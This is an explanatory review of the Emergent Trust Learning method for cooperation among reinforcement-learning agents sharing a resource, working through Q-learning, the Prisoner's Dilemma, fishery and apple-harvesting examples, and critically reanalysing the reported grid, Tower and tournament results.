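# Emergent trust learning: a trust-based update rule for cooperation among agents that share scarce resources

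## Why do self-interested learning agents use up what they share?

*In Trust We Survive* (Chen, Barbero and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Leiden University, presents Emergent Trust Learning (ETL), a small add-on for existing artificial agents that learn by trial and error while drawing on the same limited resource. An agent with ETL keeps one number, its trust state, which sums up how well recent interactions have gone and changes how the agent explores and acts. The agent's reward stays purely selfish. ETL aims to avoid the tragedy of the commons, in which agents who share a limited stock and pursue their own gain tend to exhaust it, although all of them would end up with more if all held back.

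### How an agent learns from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that repeatedly observes a situation (its state), chooses an action and receives a number (its reward). Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. The agent learns by trying actions and seeing what reward follows, without being told which action was right. It adjusts its policy to collect as much reward as it can over time.

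Q-learning is one of the simplest ways to do this. The agent keeps a table with an entry, Q, for every action in every state, and each entry is a running estimate of the long-run reward that follows from that action. After each step the agent revises the entry it has just used. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, give the standard update, which amounts to this:

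new Q = (1 − η) × old Q + η × (reward + δ × best Q in the next state)

The learning rate η sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with a reward now.

An agent that fishes from a lake might value "take 10 tons from a full lake" at 20. It takes 10 tons, receives a reward of 10, and next month finds the lake full again, where its best entry is still 20. With η = 0.1 and δ = 0.95, the settings Chen and colleagues chose for their ordinary Q-learner, the new estimate is 10 + 0.95 × 20 = 29, and the entry moves a tenth of the way there, from 20 to 20.9. If other agents had emptied the lake in the meantime, the next state would be worth nothing, the new estimate would be 10, and the entry would drop to 19. The agent takes the same action and catches the same amount of fish in both cases, but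 the value it assigns to restraint rises in the first and falls in the second.

An agent that always picked the action with the highest entry would never find out whether another action works better. Q-learners therefore usually explore by trying a random action with a small probability ε, called the exploration rate. At ε = 0.1, they do this on one step in ten.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly, yet all do worse if all do so. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces to an experiment that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran in 1950. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. In the version that most of the research on learning agents uses, the payoffs are as follows, with the row player's first:

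| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Defection is therefore always the best response, the behaviour that earns an agent the most given what its partner does. A player can work this out from its own payoffs alone. Two players who both reason this way defect and get 1 each, although they would have earned 3 each by cooperating.

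Repetition can make cooperation the better choice, because a partner can respond to a defection in later rounds. Suppose the partner cooperates until the first defection and then always defects. An agent that defects at once gets 5, then 1 in each later round, while an agent that keeps cooperating gets 3 every round. With δ = 0.95, defecting is worth 24 in total and cooperating is worth 60. With these payoffs, cooperating is better whenever δ is above one half. This holds only if the players don't know which round is the last. If they do know, they have no reason to cooperate in that round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first round.

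Tit-for-tat is a gentler strategy that cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. It won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980, the second against entrants who had all seen the results of the first. In a similar tournament some twenty years later, it finished fourteenth out of fifty. It also copes badly with mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they begin to take turns retaliating. Over a long game, even a small error rate lowers their average payoff from 3 to 2.25 a round, the same as if they chose their moves by tossing coins.

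Win-stay lose-shift, also called Pavlov, repeats its last move after a high payoff (5 or 3) and switches after a low one (1 or 0). Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*, credited it with two advantages. The first is that it corrects occasional mistakes. If one of two cooperating players who use the rule defects by mistake, that player gets 5 and keeps defecting, while the other gets 0 and switches to defection. Both then get 1 and switch back to cooperating. The second is that it exploits unconditional cooperators, because a mistaken defection against one of them earns 5 and the rule then keeps defecting. It does poorly against unconditional defectors, since it switches back to cooperation every second round and averages half a point per round. The rule uses only the agent's own last move and payoff, which makes it an early relative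 of ETL.

Much of the theory uses a simpler dilemma, the donation game, in which a player who helps loses c and the partner gains a larger benefit b. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) confirms that in a single round, mutual refusal is the only outcome in which each player is making its best response. Refusing saves exactly c, whatever the partner does. In the table above, defecting instead of cooperating gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, so numerical results in terms of b and c do not carry over to it exactly.

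### A fishery in numbers

A game with two players and two moves does not model the resource itself. A common-pool resource is a limited stock that many can draw on, such as a fishery, a pasture or a body of groundwater. It is difficult to keep anyone out, and whatever one user takes is lost to the others. Many such stocks regrow at a rate that depends on how much is left.

*Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) uses a small fishery as an example. Five agents share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month they all take a catch, and the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If each agent takes 10 tons, 50 remain, the lake refills, and they can take the same catch next month. Over a year each agent lands 120 tons.

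Now let each of them take 12 tons instead of 10:

| Month | Stock at start | Catch per agent | Left in the lake | After regrowth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 12 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 12 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

In the third month the agents want 60 tons, but only 40 remain. Two extra tons a month per agent were enough to empty the lake, and each agent has landed 32 tons instead of 120.

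An agent takes the extra fish anyway because it keeps the whole gain and bears only part of the loss. If all five agents are taking 10 tons and one of them takes an eleventh, that agent gains a whole ton. The lake is left with 49 tons and regrows to 98, so the group must catch two tons less than usual next month for the lake to recover fully. If the agents split that cut equally, the one who took the extra ton gives up 0.4 tons, or 0.38 after discounting at 0.95. It still comes out 0.62 tons ahead, while the group gives up two tons next month for one ton now. An agent alone on the lake would bear the entire loss, 1.9 tons after discounting, and would leave the extra ton in the lake.

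Garrett Hardin made the same argument about herdsmen on an open pasture in the 1968 article that made the phrase "tragedy of the commons" famous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the commons differs from simpler dilemmas because the temptation to take more grows as others hold back and leave more to take. In *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games*, Vahmian and Paarporn (2026) model several populations whose representatives each decide how hard to exploit a common resource. They find that the resource's equilibrium level falls as the number of populations grows large. In some regions of their model the resource still does not run out, so depletion is only a tendency.

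### What happens when every agent learns separately

Learning doesn't always stop agents from emptying the lake, even though they are repeatedly worse off when they do. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained five separate Q-learners on the lake for a million steps, rewarding each with its own catch. At the end, the agents asked for about 48 tons each from a full lake, emptied it in the first month and got 20 tons apiece.

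The agents use up the fish partly because of the arithmetic of the extra ton and partly because they all learn at the same time. Q-learning is sure to find the best policy when the environment follows fixed rules, but each agent's environment includes the other four agents, whose behaviour keeps changing. The start of training is especially damaging because the agents choose their requests at random. They could ask for anything from 0 to 50 tons in eight steps, so a random request averages about 21 tons and five of them total 106 on average, more than the lake holds. Most of the fish an agent leaves in the water during this period is gone by the next month, so the entries for small catches fall, as in the example where the value dropped from 20 to 19.

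Once the others are greedy, an agent does worse by holding back. If four agents ask for 50 tons each, the lake will be empty whatever the fifth one does. That agent gets 10 tons if it asks for 10, and about 20 if it asks for 50. No single agent can learn to escape this situation, because it gains nothing by changing only its own behaviour.

The same paper reports that two separate Q-learners in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma end up always defecting. Selfish learners can come to cooperate, but under fairly narrow conditions. Zheng and colleagues describe earlier work in which two Q-learners cooperated at high levels by playing win-stay lose-shift, provided they gave weight to past experience and future reward. The exploration rate may explain much of the difference. It was 0.01 in the cooperative case and 0.5 in the other, and a partner that moves at random half the time is hard to teach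 through reward or punishment. The temptation to defect was also milder in the cooperative case.

### The commons game of 2017 and what followed

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), mostly from the AI company DeepMind, describes an early and influential experiment of this kind. Agents moved around a map and collected apples. Apples regrew faster when there were more apples nearby, and a patch stripped bare stayed bare until the game restarted. The agents were Q-learners that used a neural network instead of a table, and each received reward only for the apples it collected. They could also fire a beam that removed another agent from the game for 25 steps but gave the shooter no direct reward.

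A lone agent learned to harvest sustainably, as expected from the fishery arithmetic. In groups, the agents were clumsy for roughly the first 900 rounds of play, and apples stayed plentiful. Then they became good at harvesting, and the stock collapsed in every round. At the low point they collected less than half as many apples as they had when they moved at random. After about 1,500 rounds the harvest began to recover, and it eventually rose slightly above its original level.

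The recovery came from agents learning to use the beam on one another rather than from restraint. Fewer of them were harvesting at any moment, so the apples had time to grow back. When the researchers switched the beam off, the learned behaviour was much less sustainable. When they gave it to only one agent out of twelve, that agent drove the others out of a territory and harvested carefully inside it, while the rest generally stripped the remainder of the map. Rewards became more unequal on maps where walls made a patch easy to guard. Through trial and error, the agents had learned to exclude one another, which works much as private property does.

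Even this recovery depends on the learning method. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, reproduced the 2017 result with the same kind of Q-learner. They then tried PPO, which is now more common and adjusts the policy directly, and those agents kept over-harvesting however long they trained. The researchers suspect this is because PPO relies on recent play, so once every agent is greedy, they have only greedy play to learn from. The agents stopped over-harvesting when the researchers replaced the reward with one from a shared model, trained by comparing whole rounds on how well the group had done. In one variant, the model learned to give less credit for eating an apple that had no neighbours. They tested this only in the apple game.

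### Where a designer can intervene

Changing the reward, as they did, is one of four ways a designer can intervene. It can work well, but someone has to decide what counts as a good collective outcome and control what every agent is trained on. Chen and colleagues object that agents from different organisations may share neither rewards nor training. When Bharadwaj and colleagues both rewarded each of their five fishing agents with the group's average catch and lowered the exploration rate to 0.1, the lake survived the year. The agents caught 113 tons each on average, though the split was quite unequal.

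A designer can also change what agents know about each other, for example by letting them recognise a returning partner or see a record of what a stranger has done.

Another option is to change the rules of the environment. The beam in the apple game was a rough example. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) examines a milder kind of rule, in which a learned planner decides how to allocate the resource locally and leaves each individual's strategy alone.

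The remaining option is to change how the agent itself learns, which is mainly what Kant-Q, the method that Bharadwaj and colleagues propose, does. Its agents update their tables only on steps when they all chose the same action, so each one in effect learns what happens when everybody does as it does. They learn whether their actions matched from a single yes-or-no signal. When the agents also synchronized their exploration, they settled on 10 tons each and kept the lake full, even with 200 agents on a proportionally larger lake. But the method assumes that everyone uses it, and it does not detect or punish an agent that always defects. ETL also changes the learning process but needs no shared signal. Each agent adjusts its exploration and its choices according to a trust state that it computes from its own outcomes.

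## What did the experiments show?

Chen and colleagues tested ETL in a grid world with tiles to harvest, in a tower where residents eat from one shared platform, and in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. On the measures they chose, agents with ETL outperformed the comparison agents in all three. How much of this advantage is due to trust depends on the choice of comparison agents and measures. Much of the detail on the tower and the Prisoner's Dilemma comes from first author Qianpu Chen's master's thesis, completed at Leiden in March 2025. In the thesis, Chen tested an earlier version of the method, called IE-GS, with almost the same equations.

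### The grid world

In the grid world, agents compete for tiles that hold a resource. A tile can go into cooldown, a waiting period before any agent can harvest it again. Over 30 runs, the researchers compared agents that used emergent trust learning with agents that used the same learner without trust. Both groups pursued the same individual reward. The agents with trust got into fewer conflicts, left fewer tiles in cooldown and kept more of the resource in place.

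The abstract and conclusions give the direction of these differences but not their size, such as how much conflicts fell. The researchers call the agents' own returns "competitive", which is a weaker claim than "higher". In the fishery example, restraint gave each agent a larger catch. A fuller grid benefits the agents in the same way only if they eventually harvest more from it.

This is still the best controlled of the three experiments, because the two groups differ only in the trust mechanism. But ETL keeps a record of each agent's past steps, and the mechanism affects this memory as well as exploration and the choice of action. The comparison therefore supports the mechanism as a whole without showing which of these effects matters. An agent that merely explored less might have done just as well.

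### Four agents and four units of food

The Tower environment is inspired by the 2019 film *The Platform*. Four agents each live on a separate floor. A platform carrying 4 units of food starts at the top and moves down, and each agent may eat 0, 1 or 2 units when the platform reaches its floor. After every round, the agents move to new floors at random and the platform is refilled.

Each agent has a hunger level, which changes as follows:

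hunger next round = hunger now + ΔH − κ × food eaten, up to a maximum of Hmax

Each round adds ΔH to an agent's hunger, and each unit of food it eats removes κ. An agent whose hunger reaches Hmax counts as dead. While its hunger is below Hmax, its reward in a round is the amount of food it eats (0, 1 or 2). Once its hunger has reached Hmax, its reward is −1. The reward does not depend on how the other agents fare.

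If all four agents are greedy, the top two eat 2 units each and the bottom two get nothing. Since the floors are random, each agent has an even chance of eating 2 units or none, which averages 1 unit a round. If all four share, each eats 1 unit every round, so sharing does not increase the average.

Sharing removes the risk of several empty rounds in a row. Suppose that one unit of food exactly cancels one round of hunger, which fits Chen's remark that an agent needs 1 unit to survive. Hunger then stays constant among sharers, while among greedy agents it rises or falls by one step each round with equal probability. A greedy agent three steps from the limit has a one in eight chance of dying within the next three rounds, and a random walk of this kind eventually reaches any fixed limit. The thesis gives no values for ΔH, κ or Hmax, so readers can't calculate how often greedy agents would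 have starved.

The Tower supplies 4 units of food every round regardless of what the agents do, so their choices affect only how the food is divided. In the fishery, by contrast, greedy fishing destroyed fish that would have bred. Of the three experiments, only the grid world gives evidence on whether ETL prevents a resource from running out.

### What the 90% measures

The researchers compared ETL with ordinary Q-learning and with Monte Carlo control, which updates its estimates only at the end of an episode, using the total reward collected. Both comparison methods kept their estimates in tables and explored at a fixed rate of 0.1. In the thesis, Q-learning's success rate swung between 30% and 70%, and Monte Carlo control settled lower. ETL stayed above 90% almost from the start.

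Chen and colleagues describe this as near-perfect survival. The thesis, which has the same comparison, defines the success rate as the share of agents that choose to take 0 or 1 unit. This measures restraint rather than survival, since four agents that ate nothing until they all starved would score 100%. Elsewhere in the thesis, Chen describes success in a third way, as the share of episodes in which food was left for the lower floors. The results fit the restraint definition best. When the researchers forced all the agents to be greedy, success fell to nearly zero, although two of the four agents ate 2 units in each of those rounds.

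Agents can still often go hungry when restraint is at 90%. If each agent independently holds back in 90% of rounds, and takes 1 unit when it does, at least one of the upper three agents takes 2 units in 27% of rounds, leaving nothing for the agent on the bottom floor. An agent that picked 0, 1 or 2 units at random would score 67% for restraint, close to the Q-learners' best score.

The Q-learners scored low because their reward favours taking 2 units, not because they failed to learn. The platform is full again every round and the floors are random, so an agent that leaves food behind has no more to eat later unless the others change their behaviour in response.

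ETL agents, by contrast, may not have had to discover the right portion. Their trust state runs from −1 to 1, and in the thesis's pseudocode an agent eats 1 unit if its trust is above 0.5 and its hunger is below 80% of the limit. It takes 2 if its trust is below −0.3 or its hunger is above 80%. It explores only when neither condition holds. Chen wrote the cooperative portion into the rule, so the agent only has to work out when to apply it. This would explain why the success curve is high and flat from the beginning, with hardly any visible learning. The researchers suggest instead that the agents quickly reach mutual trust and then have no reason to leave it, and both explanations could be true.

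The Tower result can't show that trust achieved more than a fixed rule of eating little would have, because trust was not compared with a simple baseline agent that has no trust state and always eats 1 unit unless it is very hungry. Such an agent would score close to 100% as long as the others did the same.

### Recovery after enforced greed

Because the curve was flat, Chen asked whether ETL only preserves a good start. To test this, the researchers made every agent take 2 units for the first 200 episodes, then let the agents follow their own rule. Success rose from near zero to about 90% by around episode 3,000.

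The thesis adds runs with 800 and 2,000 episodes of enforced greed. All the groups reached similar levels by about episode 4,000, and Chen concludes that longer greed slows recovery without preventing it. But episodes are counted from the start of the run, so these figures include the enforced phase. After 200 episodes of greed, the share of agents taking exactly 1 unit passed 80% at about episode 1,500, about 1,300 episodes after the greed ended. After 800 episodes of greed, it passed 80% at about episode 2,000, about 1,200 episodes after the greed ended. The longer greed therefore made no clear difference to recovery time between these two runs.

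This is good evidence that ETL agents can recover from a bad start, and it rules out the simplest explanation of the flat curve, that the agents repeat whatever they did first. It is weaker evidence that ETL is robust to selfish behaviour in general. The researchers forced all four agents to be greedy and then released them all at once, so the test doesn't show what ETL agents do when one of their neighbours stays greedy.

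The thesis also reports that trust hardly fell on the upper floors during the greedy phase, while on the lower floors it dropped and recovered slowly. This pattern is odd for a measure of other agents' conduct. An agent on the top floor always sees a full platform, however greedy the others are, and the thesis's rule raises trust when an agent sees food.

The thesis reports that the share of agents taking exactly 1 unit was 20–30% for nearly all of the 2,000-episode greedy phase. It should have been zero, because every agent had to take 2 units in that phase. Leftovers can't explain the difference, since four units divide evenly into two meals of 2. Either the software calculated this measure differently from its definition, or agents did not always take 2 units. The researchers promise to release their code on publication, which should show which explanation is right.

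### The 2.5-point line in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the third experiment, ETL played in a round robin with six fixed strategies: always cooperate, always defect, random play, tit-for-tat, delayed-defect and delayed-cooperate. Delayed-defect cooperates at first and switches to defecting partway through a game, and delayed-cooperate does the reverse. Each game lasted 500 rounds, and every agent started afresh in each game. The payoffs were the standard 5, 3, 1 and 0.

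The researchers ranked strategies by success rate, the share of games in which a strategy averaged more than 2.5 points a round. ETL had the highest success rate. The researchers show the rates in a bar chart and give no figures in the text.

The choice of measure matters greatly. The table below gives the expected average per round, calculated from the payoffs, for the four classic strategies when they play each other and themselves over 500 rounds.

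| | Against always cooperate | Against always defect | Against tit-for-tat | Against random | Pairings above 2.5 | Mean payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 of 4 | 1.88 |
| **Always defect** | 5 | 1 | 1.01 | 3 | 2 of 4 | 2.50 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 3 | 1.00 | 3 | 2.25 | 2 of 4 | 2.31 |
| **Random** | 4 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1 of 4 | 2.25 |

A strategy that always cooperates, one that always defects and one that reciprocates all have the same success rate. Ranking by mean payoff separates them and puts always defect first, because half of the few strategies tested never retaliate. The success rate also uses a 2.5-point threshold, so it treats 5 points a round taken from a partner that doesn't retaliate the same as 3 points earned through mutual cooperation.

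To beat these three, a strategy has to succeed in a third pairing. No strategy can average more than 1 point against always defect, so the third success has to come against the random player. Tit-for-tat averages only 2.25 points against the random player, while constant defection averages 3. An agent that cooperates with tit-for-tat and exploits the random player would therefore score 3 of 4. The measure rewards both cooperation with partners who return it and exploitation of partners who don't respond, so we can't tell from a high score alone how much of each an agent did.

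### Where the lead over tit-for-tat came from

The thesis has the figures for the earlier version. In one of its tournaments, the field consisted of IE-GS, tit-for-tat, random play and the two delayed strategies. Average payoffs per round were as follows:

| Opponent | IE-GS | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| IE-GS | 2.98 | 2.97 |
| Random | 2.25 | 2.24 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.98 | 3.00 |
| Delayed-defect | 1.47 | 1.39 |
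| Delayed-cooperate | 2.75 | 2.61 |
| **Mean** | **2.49** | **2.44** |
| **Success rate** | **66.5%** | **60.0%** |

Chen calls the last row a win rate, but the numbers fit the share of games in which an agent averages more than 2.5 points. Tit-for-tat passes 2.5 against three of the five opponents, which gives exactly 60%, and IE-GS passes it against the same three. Neither could pass it against delayed-defect, because even an agent that defected in every round would average only 1.8. IE-GS's lead of 6.5 percentage points must therefore come from games with the random player, and IE-GS must have passed 2.5 in about a third of them.

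These games lasted 100 rounds rather than 500, so tit-for-tat's single opening move accounts for its 1% cooperation with always defect. In a game that short, one random player would pass the 2.5 threshold against another by luck about one time in ten. The rest of IE-GS's successes seem to have come from games in which it defected most of the time. Its mean payoff against the random player was almost the same as tit-for-tat's, but its results varied more from game to game, so more of them passed the threshold.

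Chen attributes IE-GS's better results against the delayed strategies to trust that falls gradually after a betrayal and can be rebuilt later, which the thesis says tit-for-tat lacks. The reported scores point to a different explanation. Delayed-defect cooperates for 20 rounds and then defects for 80. Let *a* be the number of times IE-GS cooperates in the first phase and *b* the number in the second. Under the game's payoffs, IE-GS scores 180 − 2*a* − *b* points. Chen reports 147 points and 23.4 cooperative moves per game, so *a* is about 10 and *b* about 14. This means IE-GS defected in about half of the rounds in which delayed-defect cooperated. Chen's reported score for delayed-defect in the same games, 1.64 a round, is consistent with these values.

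IE-GS, the earlier version, defected in about half of the rounds while its partner was still cooperating, and cooperated in about 14 rounds after the partner betrayed it. Tit-for-tat cooperated in every round before the betrayal and in only one after it. IE-GS reacted to the betrayal more slowly than tit-for-tat, but scored higher because it had already exploited its partner.

The same calculation for delayed-cooperate gives about 12 cooperative moves by IE-GS during the 20 rounds of defection and about 66 during the 80 rounds of cooperation that followed. Tit-for-tat went back to cooperating one round after its partner did, so it can recover from a bad start. IE-GS earned more because it defected in about 13 or 14 rounds after its partner had begun to cooperate.

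For its first 20 rounds, delayed-cooperate behaves exactly like always defect. Yet IE-GS cooperated with it about 12 times in those rounds, and fewer than 5 times in a whole game against always defect. An agent that started each game afresh, with the same settings, could not have told the two apart in those rounds. Perhaps trust carried over from one game to the next, or perhaps Chen changed the settings between the two tournaments. The later paper starts every agent afresh, so ETL may behave differently there, and the thesis figures are a poor guide to the size of its lead.

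The same reasoning about the measure still applies, though. Tit-for-tat already succeeds against always cooperate and against itself, and no strategy can succeed against always defect. If the two delayed strategies switch as early in the 500-round games as they did in the thesis, the random player is again the only opponent against which ETL could outperform tit-for-tat.

The thesis's other tournament, with the classic strategies, contains an error that exaggerates IE-GS's lead over tit-for-tat. One table gives tit-for-tat a success rate of 40% and a mean payoff of 2.07, while the text gives 60% and 2.44. The table's figures rely on an entry where tit-for-tat cooperates with IE-GS only 5% of the time and earns 1.10. That entry can't be right, because tit-for-tat copies its partner and IE-GS cooperated with it 97% of the time. Replacing the 1.10 with about 2.97 makes tit-for-tat's results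 match the text, and the two strategies then tie on mean payoff at 2.44.

Chen also says that IE-GS copes better than tit-for-tat with accidental moves, but neither tournament in the thesis included them. The claim is plausible because tit-for-tat handles such mistakes badly.

### How much a small tournament can show

Researchers knew long before ETL that a strategy's ranking can depend on the measure. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, reanalysed the first of Axelrod's tournaments, which ranked 15 programs by total points. Tit-for-tat came first on points but last on the number of opponents it outscored, which was zero because it never defects more often than its partner. Across all the programs, the two rankings were practically uncorrelated. The tournament format also affected the results, as tit-for-tat won only 11% of the possible tournaments when the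 researchers divided the programs into three groups and sent the group winners to a final.

Their table of scores also makes it possible to apply the ETL measure to Axelrod's data. Over 200 rounds, an average of 2.5 points per round comes to 500 points. Tit-for-tat and the program that finished second each pass that total in 10 of their 15 pairings, and five other programs pass it in 9. The threshold removes most of the differences among the leading programs. The runner-up ties with tit-for-tat because it scored 573 points against the random player, while tit-for-tat scored 441.

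In larger tournaments, too, the strategies that earn the most are not the ones that beat the most opponents. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, ran 176 strategies against each other and repeated the tournament 50,000 times. Always defect was among the strategies that won the most matches, typically beating about 162 opponents. None of the 15 highest earners was among the 15 with the most wins. The researchers had used machine learning to train all of the top 11 earners against a large collection of opponents.

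Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, sampled from 195 strategies to create about 45,600 tournaments of varying size, length and error rate, and found no strategy that did well in all of them. The best performers tended to match their rate of cooperation to that of the field. They also observe that authors often present a new strategy as the best after testing it against only a few opponents. ETL's first place in a field of seven is an example. The strategies they used are in an open software library, and setting up a tournament takes a few lines of code, so testing ETL more widely would take fairly little work.

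The tournament included only a few strategies and notably left out win-stay lose-shift, an early relative of ETL. We therefore can't tell from the tournament whether a running trust state does better than a memory of one round.

### Which part of the method does the work?

The grid and Tower comparisons don't show how much memory, trust and exploration each contribute. The grid comparison removes trust entirely, and the Tower comparison replaces the whole learner with a different one. An ablation, which removes one part of a method to see what that part contributes, would help to separate their effects.

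The thesis comes closest to an ablation in a set of Tower runs that vary one setting at a time. One setting controls how strongly the sight of food raises trust, and cutting it from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the success rate from above 90% to about 75%. Another controls how strongly hunger lowers trust, and cutting it from 0.5 to 0.01 lowered the success rate from about 90% to 80%. Trust clearly has some effect, but four out of five agents still held back when hunger had only a fiftieth of its usual influence on trust. Chen did not test either setting at zero.

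Agents that explored at a high rate throughout did much worse on every measure than agents with moderate or low exploration, which ended at levels similar to each other. The high setting started at fully random behaviour and fell by a hundredth of a percent per episode, so these agents would still have been exploring about 60% of the time after the full 5,000 episodes. Their poor results show that an agent can't keep to any pattern while it mostly acts at random, with or without trust.

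Other research gives a reason to separate these parts. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) proved in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that ordinary Q-learners can move from constant defection to cooperation without a trust mechanism. Their agents remember the last round, explore little and start with optimistic estimates of the value of cooperation. As the agents keep defecting, their estimate of the value of defection falls towards what it actually earns. Once it drops below their estimate for cooperation, they try cooperating and can then learn win-stay lose-shift.

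Memory, starting point and exploration rate can each affect whether Q-learners cooperate. In experiments by Bertrand and colleagues, changing the starting estimates could prevent cooperation, and no run reached it at an exploration rate of 0.2. They also review earlier theoretical work that found no fully cooperative equilibrium for Q-learners without memory. Besides using trust, ETL agents differ from the baseline Q-learners in their memory, their starting point and their adaptive exploration rate. Any of these differences could be responsible for part of the gap.

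The proof can't directly explain ETL's results, because it assumes that both players share one table of estimates and requires the discount factor δ to be larger than the temptation to defect divided by the gain from mutual cooperation. With the payoffs that Chen and colleagues used, that ratio is (5 − 3) / (3 − 1) = 1, and δ is always below 1, so ordinary Q-learners could not settle on win-stay lose-shift in their version of the game. The proof does show that starting values and exploration can decide whether learners cooperate, so an experiment that changes them along with trust can't separate their effects from those of trust.

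Three more runs in the Tower would help a lot in showing which parts of the method matter. The first would fix the trust state at a high value to test whether changes in trust matter. The second would keep trust but have agents explore at the same constant rate as the Q-learners. The third would remove the stored experience.

The baselines also limit the conclusions, because both learners in the Tower used tables, and agents with neural networks may behave differently. In the apple-harvesting game, for example, switching from Q-learning to PPO stopped the agents from recovering. ETL's advantage over two simple methods is therefore weak evidence that it would outperform current ones.

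The researchers also didn't test any learner built on reciprocity or any method that uses reputation. The Prisoner's Dilemma experiments included tit-for-tat, but it is a fixed rule and does not learn. ETL's main attraction is that it needs no information about who did what, and the experiments can't show how much cooperation an agent loses by not using that information.

Finally, the populations were small, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, with four agents in the Tower and two in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a group of four, one greedy neighbour can deprive an agent of an entire meal, and that agent detects the loss immediately. In a group of hundreds, one agent's greed would barely change what each of the others receives, so a trust state that depends on an agent's own outcomes would get a much weaker signal.

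## Why should selfish learners keep cooperating under ETL?

Agents with ETL limit how much they take even though each is rewarded only for what it collects itself. One possible reason is that restraint has become each agent's best response, so an agent that took more would end up with less. Another is that an agent would still gain by taking more, but ETL keeps it from discovering this or acting on it. Both explanations predict the same behavior as long as nothing disturbs the agents. If one agent explores more or stops using ETL, however, cooperation should survive under the first explanation but may break down under the second.

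Chen and colleagues argue that agents cooperate because it helps them avoid "unstable or punishing regimes", which would make cooperation a best response. Their exploration rule allows another explanation, that agents keep cooperating because they rarely try anything else. An agent's trust state T rises with a support signal s, which measures good outcomes, and falls with a dissatisfaction signal d, which measures bad ones. When trust fluctuates by more than a set threshold, the exploration rate ε rises by 10% per step, up to 0.9. Otherwise it falls by 0.5% per step, down to a minimum. Agents that cooperate steadily have steady trust, so they explore less and less and have fewer chances to learn what they would earn by acting greedily.

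### A test for stable cooperation

Geng and colleagues derived a test for whether a pattern of behaviour is stable under learning. A pattern prescribes one action for every situation an agent can observe. The test assumes that everyone follows the pattern, apart from random exploration. The pattern is stable if, for every agent in every situation, the prescribed action earns strictly more long-run reward than any alternative, supposing that the agent returns to the pattern afterwards. If any prescribed action earns strictly less than an alternative, Q-learners can't settle on the pattern.

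The proof uses the fact that, near a pattern that passes the test, small errors in an agent's estimates don't change which action it rates highest. Every agent therefore faces neighbours whose behaviour is fixed, and in a fixed environment Q-learning corrects its own errors. The researchers show that the same test works for actor-critic learners, which adjust their policy directly using a value estimate.

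A pattern that passes the test will last once agents reach it, but the test doesn't show whether they will reach it. Several patterns can pass in the same game, and at low exploration rates constant defection is usually one of them.

### Cooperation that depends on too little exploration

In the one-shot donation game, helping fails the test at every exploration rate, because refusing always saves the cost c. Only mutual defection passes.

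Yet Geng and colleagues show that two Q-learners can also come to rest in a state where they mostly cooperate. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, had described the same effect earlier. In this state the agents rate cooperation and defection as equally good. It exists only if

ε < 1 − √(c/b)

where b is the benefit that help gives to the partner. If helping costs 1 and gives the partner 4, c/b is 1/4, its square root is 1/2, and the limit on ε is 0.5.

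Suppose ε is 0.1. While both agents rate cooperation higher, each cooperates in 95% of rounds and defects in the other 5%, because half of the random moves are the preferred one. A stray defection usually earns 4 instead of 3, so the estimate for defection rises, but slowly, because the agents rarely try it. Eventually it overtakes the estimate for cooperation and both agents start to defect. Mutual defection earns nothing, and the agents now revise the estimate for defection in 95% of rounds, so it drops fast. The estimate for cooperation hardly changes and still reflects the rounds when both cooperated. It is soon the higher of the two again, and the agents go back to cooperating.

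Geng and colleagues' formula gives the share of time that agents spend rating cooperation higher. For c/b = 1/4 it works out as follows:

| Exploration rate ε | Time spent rating cooperation higher | Moves that are cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.8% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 93% |
| 0.3 | 90% | 78% |
| 0.4 | 82% | 69% |
| just below 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 30% |

At ε = 0.1, the agents cooperate 93% of the time, but this doesn't mean they have solved the dilemma, because each agent would have earned 1 point more in every round by defecting. Above the limit, the agents compare the two actions often enough to notice that defecting earns more, and the only cooperation left comes from random moves.

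The formula assumes that both agents start with the same, fairly optimistic estimates and learn in very small steps. It is also a limit rather than a guarantee, and less exploration doesn't always mean more cooperation. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) reports simulations of the version of the dilemma that Banchio and Mantegazza used, in which cutting ε from 0.1 to 0.00001 made cooperation rarer whenever c/b was 1/4 or more.

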